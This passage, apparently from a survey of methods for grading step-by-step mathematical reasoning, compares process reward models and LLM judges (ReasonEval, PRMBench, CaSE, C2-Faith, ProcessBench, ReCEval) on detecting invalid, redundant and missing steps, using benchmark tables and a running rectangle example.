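| 2. l + w = 13 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
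| 4. The sides make 13 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 6. l² + w² = 169 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Step 2 passes both tests, step 4 is valid but redundant, and step 6 is invalid. Step 6 has a low redundancy score because it is probably wrong, which leaves little probability for the neutral class. Xia and colleagues describe redundancy as lack of utility given that a step is valid. Taken literally, that would be the neutral probability divided by the probability that the step is valid. For step 6 this is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which is above the cutoff. Their formula omits the division, so the redundancy score is meaningful only for steps that pass on validity.

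A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps:

S_validity(solution) = min(0.98, 0.95, 0.20) = 0.20

S_redundancy(solution) = max(0.08, 0.70, 0.05) = 0.70

Including the other four steps could only lower the first number or raise the second. The minimum suits validity, because one false step can break a derivation however good the rest is. But the maximum is too harsh for redundancy, because one repeated line gives a 40-step proof the same score as a proof that repeats itself throughout.

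### Finding errors is easier than finding redundancy

Xia and colleagues tested the validity and redundancy scores on different sets of solutions. For validity, undergraduates with a strong background in mathematics read solutions by two families of maths models, Abel and WizardMath. The researchers kept 159 solutions that reached the right final answer, 83 with an incorrect step and 76 without. For redundancy, they took 300 solutions from the test portion of PRM800K, half of them with redundant steps.

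The table gives results for judging whole solutions, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is averaged over the flawed and unflawed classes. AUC is the chance that a grader ranks a random flawed solution as worse than a random unflawed one, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Grader | Errors: F1 | Errors: AUC | Redundancy: F1 | Redundancy: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, 34 billion parameters | 79.6 | 90.8 | 58.3 | 62.7 |
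| ReasonEval, best 7-billion version | 78.6 | 87.5 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 with a grading prompt | 73.2 | – | 57.1 | – |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | 70.1 | 77.3 | 50.4 | 54.5 |

Math-Shepherd is a process reward model trained on automatic labels instead of human ones. The labels have only two classes, correct and incorrect, so the model cannot mark a step as correct but useless. Its results on detecting redundant steps are close to guessing.

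ReasonEval was the best grader of both kinds of flaw, but its lead on redundancy was small and its scores there were poor. The redundancy test should have favoured it, because the test labels came from the same project as its training labels, whereas the error test used solutions in an unfamiliar style. Base models that were better at mathematics tended to make better error detectors, but not clearly better redundancy detectors. Xia and colleagues attribute the weaker results on redundancy to the ambiguity of the concept.

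They also found that averaging the steps' redundancy scores worked slightly better than taking the maximum, raising the AUC from 62.7 to 64.2 for the largest model. Averaging probably helped by smoothing out noise in the individual scores. They kept the maximum anyway, partly because they expected future models to be less noisy.

ReasonEval was not trained on labelled solutions to grade-school word problems, but its largest version still located wrong steps in them with an F1 of 73.5, compared with 69.0 for GPT-4.

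### Better answers without better working

Xia and colleagues then used ReasonEval to examine models whose answers had improved. They sampled 100 solutions per MATH problem from each model and measured how many of the solutions with right answers contained an incorrect step.

An older WizardMath model with 70 billion parameters got 18.7% of answers right, and 16.5% of those right answers had faulty working. A newer one with 7 billion parameters got 31.0% right, but a similar share of those, 16.7%, had faulty working. Across all the models, the share of right answers with faulty working fell at first as accuracy rose, then levelled off at about 20%.

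These percentages depend on ReasonEval's scores and on a validity cutoff of 0.25, lower than its usual 0.5. When people checked two of the models by hand, they found rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. But the researchers had used the same hand checks to help choose the cutoff, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All the models are also old and weak by current standards, so the plateau at 20% may not hold for newer ones.

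Solutions with wrong answers had higher redundancy scores than those with right ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model writes more steps that make no progress when it can't work out how to proceed. The Abel models also scored high on redundancy because they usually began by restating the problem, which ReasonEval counts as redundant even though a teacher might welcome it.

The researchers also used the scores to choose training data. They took 10,000 solutions written by GPT-3.5 and removed those with low validity or high redundancy, which left 57%. A model trained on the remaining solutions got 22.0% of MATH problems right, compared with 22.2% when trained on the full set and 20.0% when trained on a random selection of the same size.

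### PRMBench: flaws other than plain errors

ReasonEval's redundancy test covered only a few graders. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on nine kinds of flaw, including redundancy and circular logic. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular flaw. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark's 6,216 examples and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

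In PRMBench, a step is redundant if removing it leaves the solution path correct. If A leads to B, the redundant version goes from A to C to B. Circular logic goes from A to C, back to A and then to B, for instance from l + w = 13 to 2l + 2w = 26 and back to l + w = 13. This is a form of repetition, unlike the circular reasoning on RefGrader's list of faults, in which an argument assumes its own conclusion.

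The scores below combine a grader's success on both flawed and sound steps. Random guessing scores 50. "False statements" are steps that contradict established facts.

| Grader | False statements | Redundancy | Circular logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, prompted | 72.9 | 68.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 66.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
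| ReasonEval-7B | 62.1 | 61.0 | 50.1 |
| Average of 14 open process reward models | 61.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |

Among the process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the best at spotting false statements but no better than chance at spotting redundancy. ReasonEval-7B was the best at spotting redundancy, as expected from its extra training label, but no better than chance at spotting circular logic. Some general-purpose models given a grading prompt, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, beat ReasonEval-7B on both redundancy and circular logic, but GPT-4o did worse than ReasonEval-7B on redundancy.

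Many graders accepted too many flawed steps. ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of sound steps but only 21.2% of flawed ones. A grader with this bias can look accurate on mostly sound solutions while missing most of the flaws.

The human scores are less certain than the rest. Three volunteers judged 50 examples of each flaw, and each volunteer took three of the nine sets, so each human score seems to be based on one person's judgments.

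Song and colleagues also had seven process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to each problem. A model's PRMBench score had almost no correlation with how often its choice had the right answer. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 overall on PRMBench, below chance, yet 74.3% of its choices were right, against 73.4% for a Qwen model that scored 65.5. All seven models were within about 2.5 points of each other at choosing answers, so their order could easily be noise. Still, a model's success at choosing right answers clearly doesn't show whether it can recognise a flawed step.

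### Valid steps that nobody needs

In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) focus entirely on steps that are true but unhelpful. They argue that a problem rarely has a single correct list of necessary steps, because several derivations may be valid and people disagree about what to leave out. So they define necessity only by comparison. They start from an existing solution and add material that must not advance it beyond the step it accompanies. This makes the added material less efficient than the original by construction, and nobody has to decide whether the original steps were necessary in themselves.

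The originals are human-written solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One of them contains the step "Adults = 10 * 8 = 80", for the cost of ten tickets at $8. Lee and Yu alter such steps in five ways:

- copy the step exactly;
- paraphrase it;
- split it into tiny steps, such as identifying the number of adults and then identifying the number to multiply by;
- add a circular check, such as dividing 80 by 10 to get 8 and multiplying by 10 to get 80 again;
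- add a true but irrelevant remark, such as that the family spent its money on tickets and not on snacks.

A simple program made the copies and GPT-4o wrote the rest. The resulting benchmark, RIV-GSM8K, has 7,473 altered solutions with 20,181 inefficient steps and 32,780 original ones. Lee and Yu checked 30 examples of each type GPT-4o wrote. All 30 circular checks and 29 of the 30 irrelevant remarks met the rules. Four of the 30 splits failed, mostly because the original step was too simple to divide.

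They compared existing graders with CAID, their own method, which needs no training. CAID uses two small language models to measure how similar a step is to the previous step and to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it changes a numerical representation of the solution so far. Based on these measurements, CAID keeps the step, removes it, or marks it for merging with its neighbours.

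The table shows the percentage of added steps that each grader kept, followed by the percentage of original steps it kept. A good grader keeps a low percentage of added steps and a high percentage of original ones.

| Added material | ReasonEval-34B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | CAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 78 / 96 | 84 / 95 | 0 / 58 |
| Paraphrase | 73 / 95 | 89 / 95 | 2 / 56 |
| Tiny steps | 76 / 96 | 91 / 95 | 20 / 51 |
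| Circular check | 38 / 93 | 87 / 96 | 2 / 48 |
| Irrelevant remark | 3 / 91 | 90 / 95 | 16 / 52 |

Lee and Yu conclude that graders focused on validity are "essentially blind to inefficiency". That is fair for the Qwen model, although a validity grader should accept a true statement even when it is repeated. It is too strong for ReasonEval, which has a redundancy score and rejected nearly all the irrelevant remarks while keeping 91% of the original steps. However, ReasonEval is weak at detecting repetition, the simplest kind of redundancy.

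CAID's low first numbers are also hard to interpret alone, because a grader that rejected every step would score zero throughout, and CAID rejects or merges about half of the original steps. On circular checks and irrelevant remarks, ReasonEval separates added from original steps better than CAID does. CAID's result on copies is perfect by design, since a copy placed directly after the original has the highest possible similarity to the step before it and is always removed. In the rectangle solution, step 3 comes between step 2 and its restatement in step 4, so the similarity test would compare step 4 with step 3 (lw = 40) and could easily miss the repetition.

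Lee and Yu defend the rejection of original steps by noting that CAID marks 98.5% of them for merging and 1.5% for removal. To test whether such steps can be shortened, they had Llama-3.1-8B solve problems, compressed its working according to CAID's verdicts, and had it produce the answer again from the shorter version. On GSM8K, the working shrank by 31% and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half of the steps at random shortened the working by about as much but reduced accuracy to 66.7%.

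Deleting the steps with little measured progress, instead of merging them, reduced accuracy to 76.7%. Lee and Yu take this to mean that some of these steps hold the argument together. On this reading, a step can add almost nothing to the derivation and still be needed by a later step.

### Is necessity harder to label than correctness?

Lee and Yu object that ReasonEval learned redundancy from human labels, and that people can't define necessity as consistently as correctness. The PRM800K guide supports them by acknowledging that a labeller could defend either +1 or 0 for the line n! = 1·2·…·n, since recalling the definition might be the first step of a solution or a statement of the obvious.

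*PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that answer questions by searching for documents. One language model labelled the steps and a stronger one audited the labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added new useful information. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit, and neither labeller was human, so this is at best suggestive evidence for mathematics.

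People did almost as well on redundancy as on false statements in PRMBench, but GPT-4o had inserted the redundant steps there on purpose. Deliberate padding is easier to recognise than unnecessary lines in an ordinary solution.

Usefulness is hard to label partly because, unlike correctness, it depends on when the grader judges the step. A labeller reading in order would give step 3 of the rectangle solution, lw = 40, a +1, because any sound route from there needs the area or something equivalent. But this solver drops the 2lw term in step 6 and never uses the area, so deleting step 3 would leave the rest of the solution unchanged. Step 3 is therefore useful by PRM800K's definition but redundant if the test is whether later lines need it.

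Lee and Yu build pairs of better and worse solutions, so they don't need to ask people to settle this. But their method treats the original steps as the standard, and some of those are redundant too. In one GSM8K solution, the line "Child = 44/11 = 4" comes just before "Each child's ticket is $4". The benchmark counts the second line as a step to keep, although it would count a paraphrase that GPT-4o inserted in the same place as a step to reject.

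## Language models as judges of single steps: CaSE and C2-Faith

A general-purpose language model can grade steps without training on step labels. It needs only a prompt that contains the problem, the step and a question about the step. The prompt writer has to decide how much of the solution to include. A judge model that sees all of it may accept a weak step because later steps seem to support it. In the rectangle solution, for example, step 7 ends with the same √89 as step 1, which makes step 1 look confirmed.

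Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, prevent this with *causal stepwise evaluation*, or CaSE. When the judge grades step k, it sees the problem and steps 1 to k, and nothing after that. It considers one property at a time:

Eval_property(step k | problem, steps 1 to k − 1)

The property is either relevance or coherence. A step has *relevance* if it draws on the problem and addresses a necessary part of the solution. It has *coherence* if it follows logically from the preceding steps. The word "causal" refers to the order in which a model writes, where each step can depend only on earlier text. It does not refer to causal influence.

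Coherence in this sense is close to causal connection. It is stricter than the survey's criterion of the same name, which requires only that earlier steps supply what a step presupposes. Relevance combines factuality with utility, so a failing mark doesn't show whether the step misstates the problem or just doesn't help solve it.

### Steps 1 and 7 with the later steps hidden

A CaSE judge grading step 1 of the rectangle solution is given only the problem and that step. The step should pass on relevance, since the problem asks for the diagonal, and fail on coherence, since no reasoning comes before it. Hiding step 7 removes the false confirmation, but a judge that tests only for entailment would still pass step 1, so the prompt must require the reasons to be written out.

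Step 7 is harder to judge. A judge that compares it with step 6 should fail it on coherence, but the prefix also contains step 1, which has the same content, so "the diagonal is √89" follows trivially. Prefix-only judging therefore still lets a judge use step 1 to support step 7, although it prevents the reverse.

One remedy is to show the judge its earlier verdicts. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a grader that reads each earlier step together with the label it gave that step, correct or incorrect. If the grader labeled step 1 incorrect, that label gives it a reason not to rely on step 1 when judging step 7. The grader found the first error but then failed to judge the rest of the chain consistently in 45.1% of cases without this history and 35.5% with it.

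### How much does hiding the later steps help?

To compare CaSE with human judgment, Do and colleagues built two small datasets, MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH. Each has 100 solutions by older maths models, and half of the solutions contain an error. Labels for correctness already existed, so six experts in mathematics education, three per dataset, marked every step as passing or failing on relevance and on coherence.

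A solution can be relevant and coherent throughout and still contain an error. In MRa-GSM8K, 52% of such solutions still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the other solutions with errors. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that relevance and coherence help a solver succeed. The 52% figure also means that grading only the final answer would give full marks to about half of the relevant and coherent solutions that contain errors.

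The next table shows how well four judges matched the experts on MRa-MATH, measured by F1 averaged over passing and failing steps. The first number in each cell is for a judge that saw the whole solution, and the second is for CaSE.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
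| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.82 |

The smallest model improved a lot, but the stronger models barely changed on relevance and coherence, and Qwen2.5-32B got slightly worse on coherence. The stronger models' clearest gains were on correctness, which isn't one of the two properties CaSE was designed for.

Do and colleagues attribute the gains to removing hindsight, but the comparison also seems to change the size of the task. A CaSE judge grades one step, while the other judge grades a whole solution, so a small model might improve just because its task is shorter. A cleaner test would have the judge grade one step per prompt in both conditions and vary only whether the later steps are visible.

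Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding the later steps makes grading less accurate, because a model working through a hard problem may write something that looks like a mistake but turns out to be a necessary detour. In their analysis, a grader that could not see the later steps put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, and showing it those steps cut this to 15.7%. The argument makes sense for their example, a reasoning trace with backtracking. A written solution should contain no such detours, so the argument should not apply there.

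The right amount of context also depends on the property being judged. A judge can assess causal connection without the later steps but may need them to assess usefulness, for example to detect that the rectangle solver never uses step 3.

### Choosing training data by relevance and coherence

Do and colleagues also used CaSE to choose training examples. They kept 1,000 of 159,000 solutions by a Gemini model, choosing ones in which every step passed on both properties. They compared this set with s1K, 1,000 solutions that other researchers had picked from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality. A 32-billion-parameter model got 36.7% of test problems right after training on the CaSE selection and 30.0% after training on s1K. The corresponding scores were 24.4% and 18.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 18.9% and 16.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

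These percentages are consistent with three runs on AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, so the largest gain is only two more problems per run. The share of the 32-billion-parameter model's solutions in which every step was judged relevant also rose, from 46.7% to 60.0%, and the share in which every step was judged coherent rose from 46.7% to 53.3%. But CaSE also produced these scores, so the model may partly have learned what this kind of judge accepts.

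### C2-Faith: a bad step in a known place

Tests like these depend on expert labels, which are expensive and sometimes debatable. Mittal and Arike (2026) avoid them in *C²-Faith* by damaging good solutions in known ways. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, with a median length of 13 steps, in which people had labelled every step +1. In each one, they chose a step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it no longer followed. They told the model to keep the step plausible on its own, and suggested flipping a comparison, swapping quantities, adding an unwarranted assumption or applying the wrong rule.

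In the first experiment, a judge sees the steps up to the altered one and decides whether that step follows, much as in CaSE. Mittal and Arike tested three models from 2025 and ran each judge a second time with the original step in place, where flagging that step counts as a false alarm.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |
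| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest detection rate but the smallest difference between the shares of altered and sound steps it flags. It flagged 12 percentage points more of the altered steps than GPT-4.1, but also 18 points more of the sound ones. Detection alone is a poor measure because a judge can raise it by flagging more steps of both kinds. A judge that flagged every step would detect 100% of the altered ones, but its difference would be 0, the same as for a judge that flagged steps at random.

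Subtracting the two rates gives them equal weight, even though most solutions have far more sound steps than bad ones. Suppose a 13-step solution has one bad step and the false-alarm rates above apply to the other 12. DeepSeek-V3.1 would then flag 12 × 0.296 ≈ 3.6 sound steps on average, and o4-mini about 1.2. A person who rechecks every flagged step might accept the extra work to miss fewer errors, but a program that discards any solution with a flagged step would lose many sound solutions with either judge.

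Some of the false alarms may come from the prompt. The published prompt has a slot for the previous steps but none for the problem. Unless that slot also included the problem, a step that takes a fact from the problem statement, as steps 2 and 3 of the rectangle solution do, would look unsupported.

Mittal and Arike also suggest combining the three judges, because they missed different steps and together could catch more than 98% of the altered ones. This would mean flagging a step whenever any judge does. The false-alarm rate would then be at least 29.6%, because it would include every false alarm from DeepSeek-V3.1.

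### Detecting an error without locating it

The task in the second experiment is much closer to what a marker does. The judge reads the whole solution and gives the number of the first step that doesn't follow, or reports that every step follows.

| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Exact step found | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
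| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

A judge gets credit for detection here if it flags any step, so the difference between the first two columns is the share of altered solutions in which it flagged the wrong one. That share was 26% for o4-mini and about 32% for the other two judges. When the judges flagged a step, it was within two places of the right one 76% to 81% of the time.

On average, the judges also placed the error too early, by 1.2 steps for o4-mini and by less for the others. Mittal and Arike think a judge stops at the first suspicious step. The last column fits this explanation, since a judge that flags so many sound solutions will often flag a sound step before it reaches the bad one.

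False alarms are more frequent on whole solutions partly because there are more steps to object to. If o4-mini flagged each of 13 sound steps independently with probability 0.104, it would flag at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.104)¹³ ≈ 0.76.

The actual rate was 40.4%, so the judge seems more lenient, or at least more consistent, when it reads everything together. Some of the solutions that the benchmark counts as false alarms may also contain real flaws that the PRM800K labellers missed.

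Subtracting false alarms changes the ranking here too. GPT-4.1 flags slightly more of the altered solutions than DeepSeek-V3.1, but after the subtraction it scores lower, at 34.4 compared with 39.1. o4-mini scores 53.8.

### Steps that are missing

A solution can also fail because it is missing an inference. Mittal and Arike use *coverage* to mean that no inferences are missing, and they test it by deleting 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random. In a 13-step solution, eight steps count as the middle, so a 70% deletion removes six steps and leaves seven.

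The judges scored what remained on a scale from 0 (no reasoning present) to 4 (all of it present), without being told that anything was missing. To get reference scores, Mittal and Arike gave GPT-4.1 the original solution and the deleted steps and had it apply the same scale.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
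| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges still gave about 3 out of 4, a score that means most of the relevant steps are present. They also ranked the solutions poorly, so subtracting a point from every score wouldn't fix the problem. The correlation between a judge's scores and the reference scores was at most 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was practically zero at 10% deletion.

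It is less certain how generous the judges were, because GPT-4.1 is both a judge and the source of the reference scores. Mittal and Arike reply that o4-mini's average was closer to the references than GPT-4.1's own at every level of deletion, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. But the references could still be wrong, because a grader shown a list of six deleted steps may mark the solution down even where a reader could easily fill the gaps. Without human scores to compare it with, the reference score of 2.17 is only GPT-4.1's estimate, made with more information than the judges had.

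The scale also does not measure whether the reasoning is sound. The rectangle solution lacks the subtraction of 2lw, so it should lose at least a point for coverage, but the false equation in step 6 would not lower its score further.

### What the altered steps test

C2-Faith is meant to test whether a judge can tell that a step doesn't follow, but most of its altered steps are probably also false. In 247 of the 450, the rewrite changed a number or an operator and little else, for instance turning "add 19x" into "subtract 19x". Such a change usually makes a true equation false, and a judge can catch that by checking the calculation, without asking whether the step follows.

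The results fit this reading. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It did worst on moderate rewrites, catching 81% of them, compared with 93% to 95% of the number and operator changes. The steps it wrongly accepted were more often procedural, with words like "let" and "substitute".

The benchmark therefore contains many steps like step 6 of the rectangle solution and few like steps 1 and 7, which are true but not derived. One published example comes close to the second kind. It replaces "5! = 120" with "4! = 24", which is true but presumably not what the solution needs. An experimenter could test causal connection more directly by putting a true line from late in a solution before the steps that justify it, because a judge that only checks truth would miss the error.

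### Errors that models make on their own

Judges may also behave differently with errors that arise naturally than with planted ones. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four sources, from grade-school exercises to olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. Up to five experts reviewed each solution, and the researchers discarded those on which no three agreed, roughly 30%.

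ProcessBench again shows that a right answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K) to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

A judge has to name the exact step in flawed solutions and accept the sound ones. These are the results for three judges from 2024, prompted in the same way:

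| Judge | MATH: exact step found | MATH: sound solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: exact step found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 76.6% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 95.1% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

Process reward models did worse. Math-Shepherd found the exact step in only 14.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The larger version of GPRM, which came two years later, reached 72.5%, still a little below o1-mini.

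The o1-mini results on ProcessBench are surprising next to those from C2-Faith. On solutions to problems from the same MATH collection, o1-mini found the exact faulty step 83.5% of the time and flagged 4.9% of the sound solutions. Its successor, o4-mini, found the exact step 68.0% of the time in C2-Faith and flagged 40.4% of the sound solutions. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading mathematics. ProcessBench solutions are shorter, and the rule that three experts must agree removes many doubtful cases. The prompts also differ. In ProcessBench the judge is told to find an error, while in C2-Faith it is told to find a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, and a strict judge could flag any small leap on those grounds. The high false-alarm rates in C2-Faith may therefore be due as much to the wording of the question as to the judges' ability.

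Even "the first error" can be ambiguous. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, so one expert might mark step 1 of the rectangle solution and another step 6. A judge would get no credit for choosing the step that wasn't labeled, although both steps are faulty.

Exact localization scores should also be compared with what a judge could get by guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that a guess based only on a step's position would be right for about 19% to 23% of the flawed solutions in three of the four sets. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, got between 32% and 52%, so they clearly use the content of the steps, but on Omni-MATH they beat the position-based guess by only about 10 points.

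### Later judges

No one seems to have repeated C2-Faith directly with the models of late 2026, but several related tests include newer judges. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located errors in solutions with wrong answers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the places it had marked and agreed that 42 (87.5%) were real errors. This suggests that few of the flagged steps were sound, but it doesn't show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed. The test also doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra flags errors in sound solutions, because every solution had a wrong answer.

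*CatchBench* (2026) sets a harder task. The judge reads the record of a failed agent run, in which a model took a series of actions to try to complete a task, and names the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.5 was right 45.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% on repeated runs. A decisive mistake in an agent run differs from the first invalid step in a derivation, but the result shows that newer models are still better at recognizing that something went wrong than at finding where.

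In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in proofs for the 2025 USA olympiad and had 20 models mark them out of 7. No model agreed with the human marks as closely as two human markers agreed with each other. However, the dataset has only 48 proofs, and a judge can find the faulty step and still give the wrong overall mark.

### Open-ended answers

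Questions in medicine or law often have no reference answer, and a good argument may make its conclusion likely without proving it. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* tests judges on this kind of reasoning. Its dataset, UroReason, contains 40 real cases from children's urology. For each case, a small Qwen model recommended a next step and explained why. Two physicians labelled the segments of its reasoning, 305 in total across the cases. A segment counted as problematic if it was wrong, only partly true, or hedged. The published rates imply that 145 of the 305 were problematic.

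Judge models accepted most of those 145 segments. The best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, flagged 43.4% of them, and the worst, Qwen3-30B, flagged 4.1%. Qwen3-30B also flagged 4.4% of the sound segments, so its verdicts did not help distinguish unsound segments from sound ones.

The physicians' labels partly explain the low rates. The physicians judged whether each segment was clinically appropriate, which requires knowledge that the case notes may not contain. In one case, the model used real findings to support reassurance and no further imaging, while the physician wanted more tests and follow-up. A judge without specialist knowledge might find nothing wrong with the model's reasoning. Hedged statements also counted as problematic, although they can be well supported.

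The paper proposes an alternative in which the language model only labels how a small set of earlier segments relates to a later one, for example as entailing it, making it plausible, or contradicting it. A program then gives the final verdict. It works backwards from each segment and looks for a complete chain of support that ends in the facts of the case. If a segment depends on two premises together, both need their own support. A segment with no usable support is an *orphan*, and one whose support rests on unsupported premises is *unsupported*.

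This would fix the weakness that prefix-only judging showed in the rectangle solution. If the language model finds no support for step 1, step 1 is an orphan, and it can't count as support for step 7. But the method doesn't check whether the starting points are true, so a careful argument from a false premise would pass.

The next table applies the subtraction from C2-Faith to these results. "Audit" means that the model only labelled relations and the program decided.

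| Grader | Problematic segments flagged | Sound segments flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.7% | 10.0% | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.4% | 18.1% | 25.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.8% | 1.2% | 21.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.7% | 5.0% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.1% | 4.4% | −0.3 |
| Audit with GPT-OSS-120B | 64.1% | 47.5% | 16.6 |
| Audit with Gemma 4 | 60.7% | 48.1% | 12.6 |
| Audit with Qwen3-30B | 51.0% | 40.6% | 10.4 |

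The paper concludes that the audit is more reliable than direct judging. It uses a different measure, the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of problematic ones flagged. This penalises a grader that does much better on one than the other. The audit with GPT-OSS-120B scores highest, at 0.577, just ahead of GPT-5.4 mini at 0.568 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.560.

Measured by subtraction, it falls well behind both. The audit greatly improves Qwen3-30B, makes almost no difference to GPT-OSS-120B and makes Gemma 4 worse. It catches more of the problematic segments mainly because it flags more segments overall, including nearly half of the sound ones. That may be acceptable if a physician reviews every flag, but it would be a poor basis for deciding automatically which reasoning to trust.

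The same judges also read 100 olympiad solutions with step labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 45.6% of the bad steps and 2.8% of the sound ones, a difference of 42.8 percentage points, compared with 30.7 on the clinical cases. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference was 42.0 points on the olympiad solutions and 25.3 on the clinical cases. Both judges separated bad steps from sound ones much less well on the clinical cases, but Claude missed more than half of the bad steps in both fields, so its tendency to accept them isn't specific to medicine.

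## Measuring progress as a rise in the chance of a right answer

Some graders score a step by how much it raises a solver's probability of reaching the correct answer, rather than by a judge model's assessment of the step. They compare the probability just before the step with the probability just after it.

The grader can estimate these probabilities by using the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the answer, or by having the model finish the solution many times and counting how often the answer is right.

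### ReCEval: how much a step tells a model about the answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, use this to score the *informativeness* of step i:

info-gain(i) = log p(answer | steps 1 to i) − log p(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

If a step doubles the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A step that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and a step that lowers it gets a negative score. The gains of all the steps add up to the log of the last probability divided by the first. With those two probabilities fixed, a higher score for one step means a lower total for the rest.

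Progress here is measured towards the answer the solution itself reaches, so a solution that moves steadily towards a wrong answer can score well. The grader, ReCEval, therefore scores correctness separately. It splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and a second model estimates whether the premises entail the conclusion. ReCEval also checks that the conclusion doesn't contradict the problem or an earlier conclusion.

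### Why the solver has to be limited

Ordinary information theory would give every valid deduction a score of zero, because it measures the uncertainty left for a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from the facts. For that reasoner, a perimeter of 26 and an area of 40 already determine a rectangle's diagonal, so the line l + w = 13 adds nothing. Graders that judge novelty by logical entailment have the same problem.

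Prasad and colleagues avoid it with *V-information*, where V stands for a particular family of models. The information that X carries about Y is the amount by which X reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in that family:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The usual predictor is T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model trained on human-written solutions. A model that small can't work out a diagonal in one go, so a step that does part of the calculation makes the answer more probable. The drawback is that the score depends on the model as well as the step. A step that scores high with a weak solver may score close to zero with a strong one.

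Prasad and colleagues tested the informativeness score by adding useless steps to science explanations and measuring how well the score separated the damaged explanations from intact ones. They expressed this as a correlation, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means chance. ROSCOE is an earlier set of automatic scores, based largely on comparing the text of the steps.

| Added step | ReCEval informativeness | Best ROSCOE score |
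|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| True but irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Comparing text is enough to find a copy, but information gain does better when the useless step looks new.

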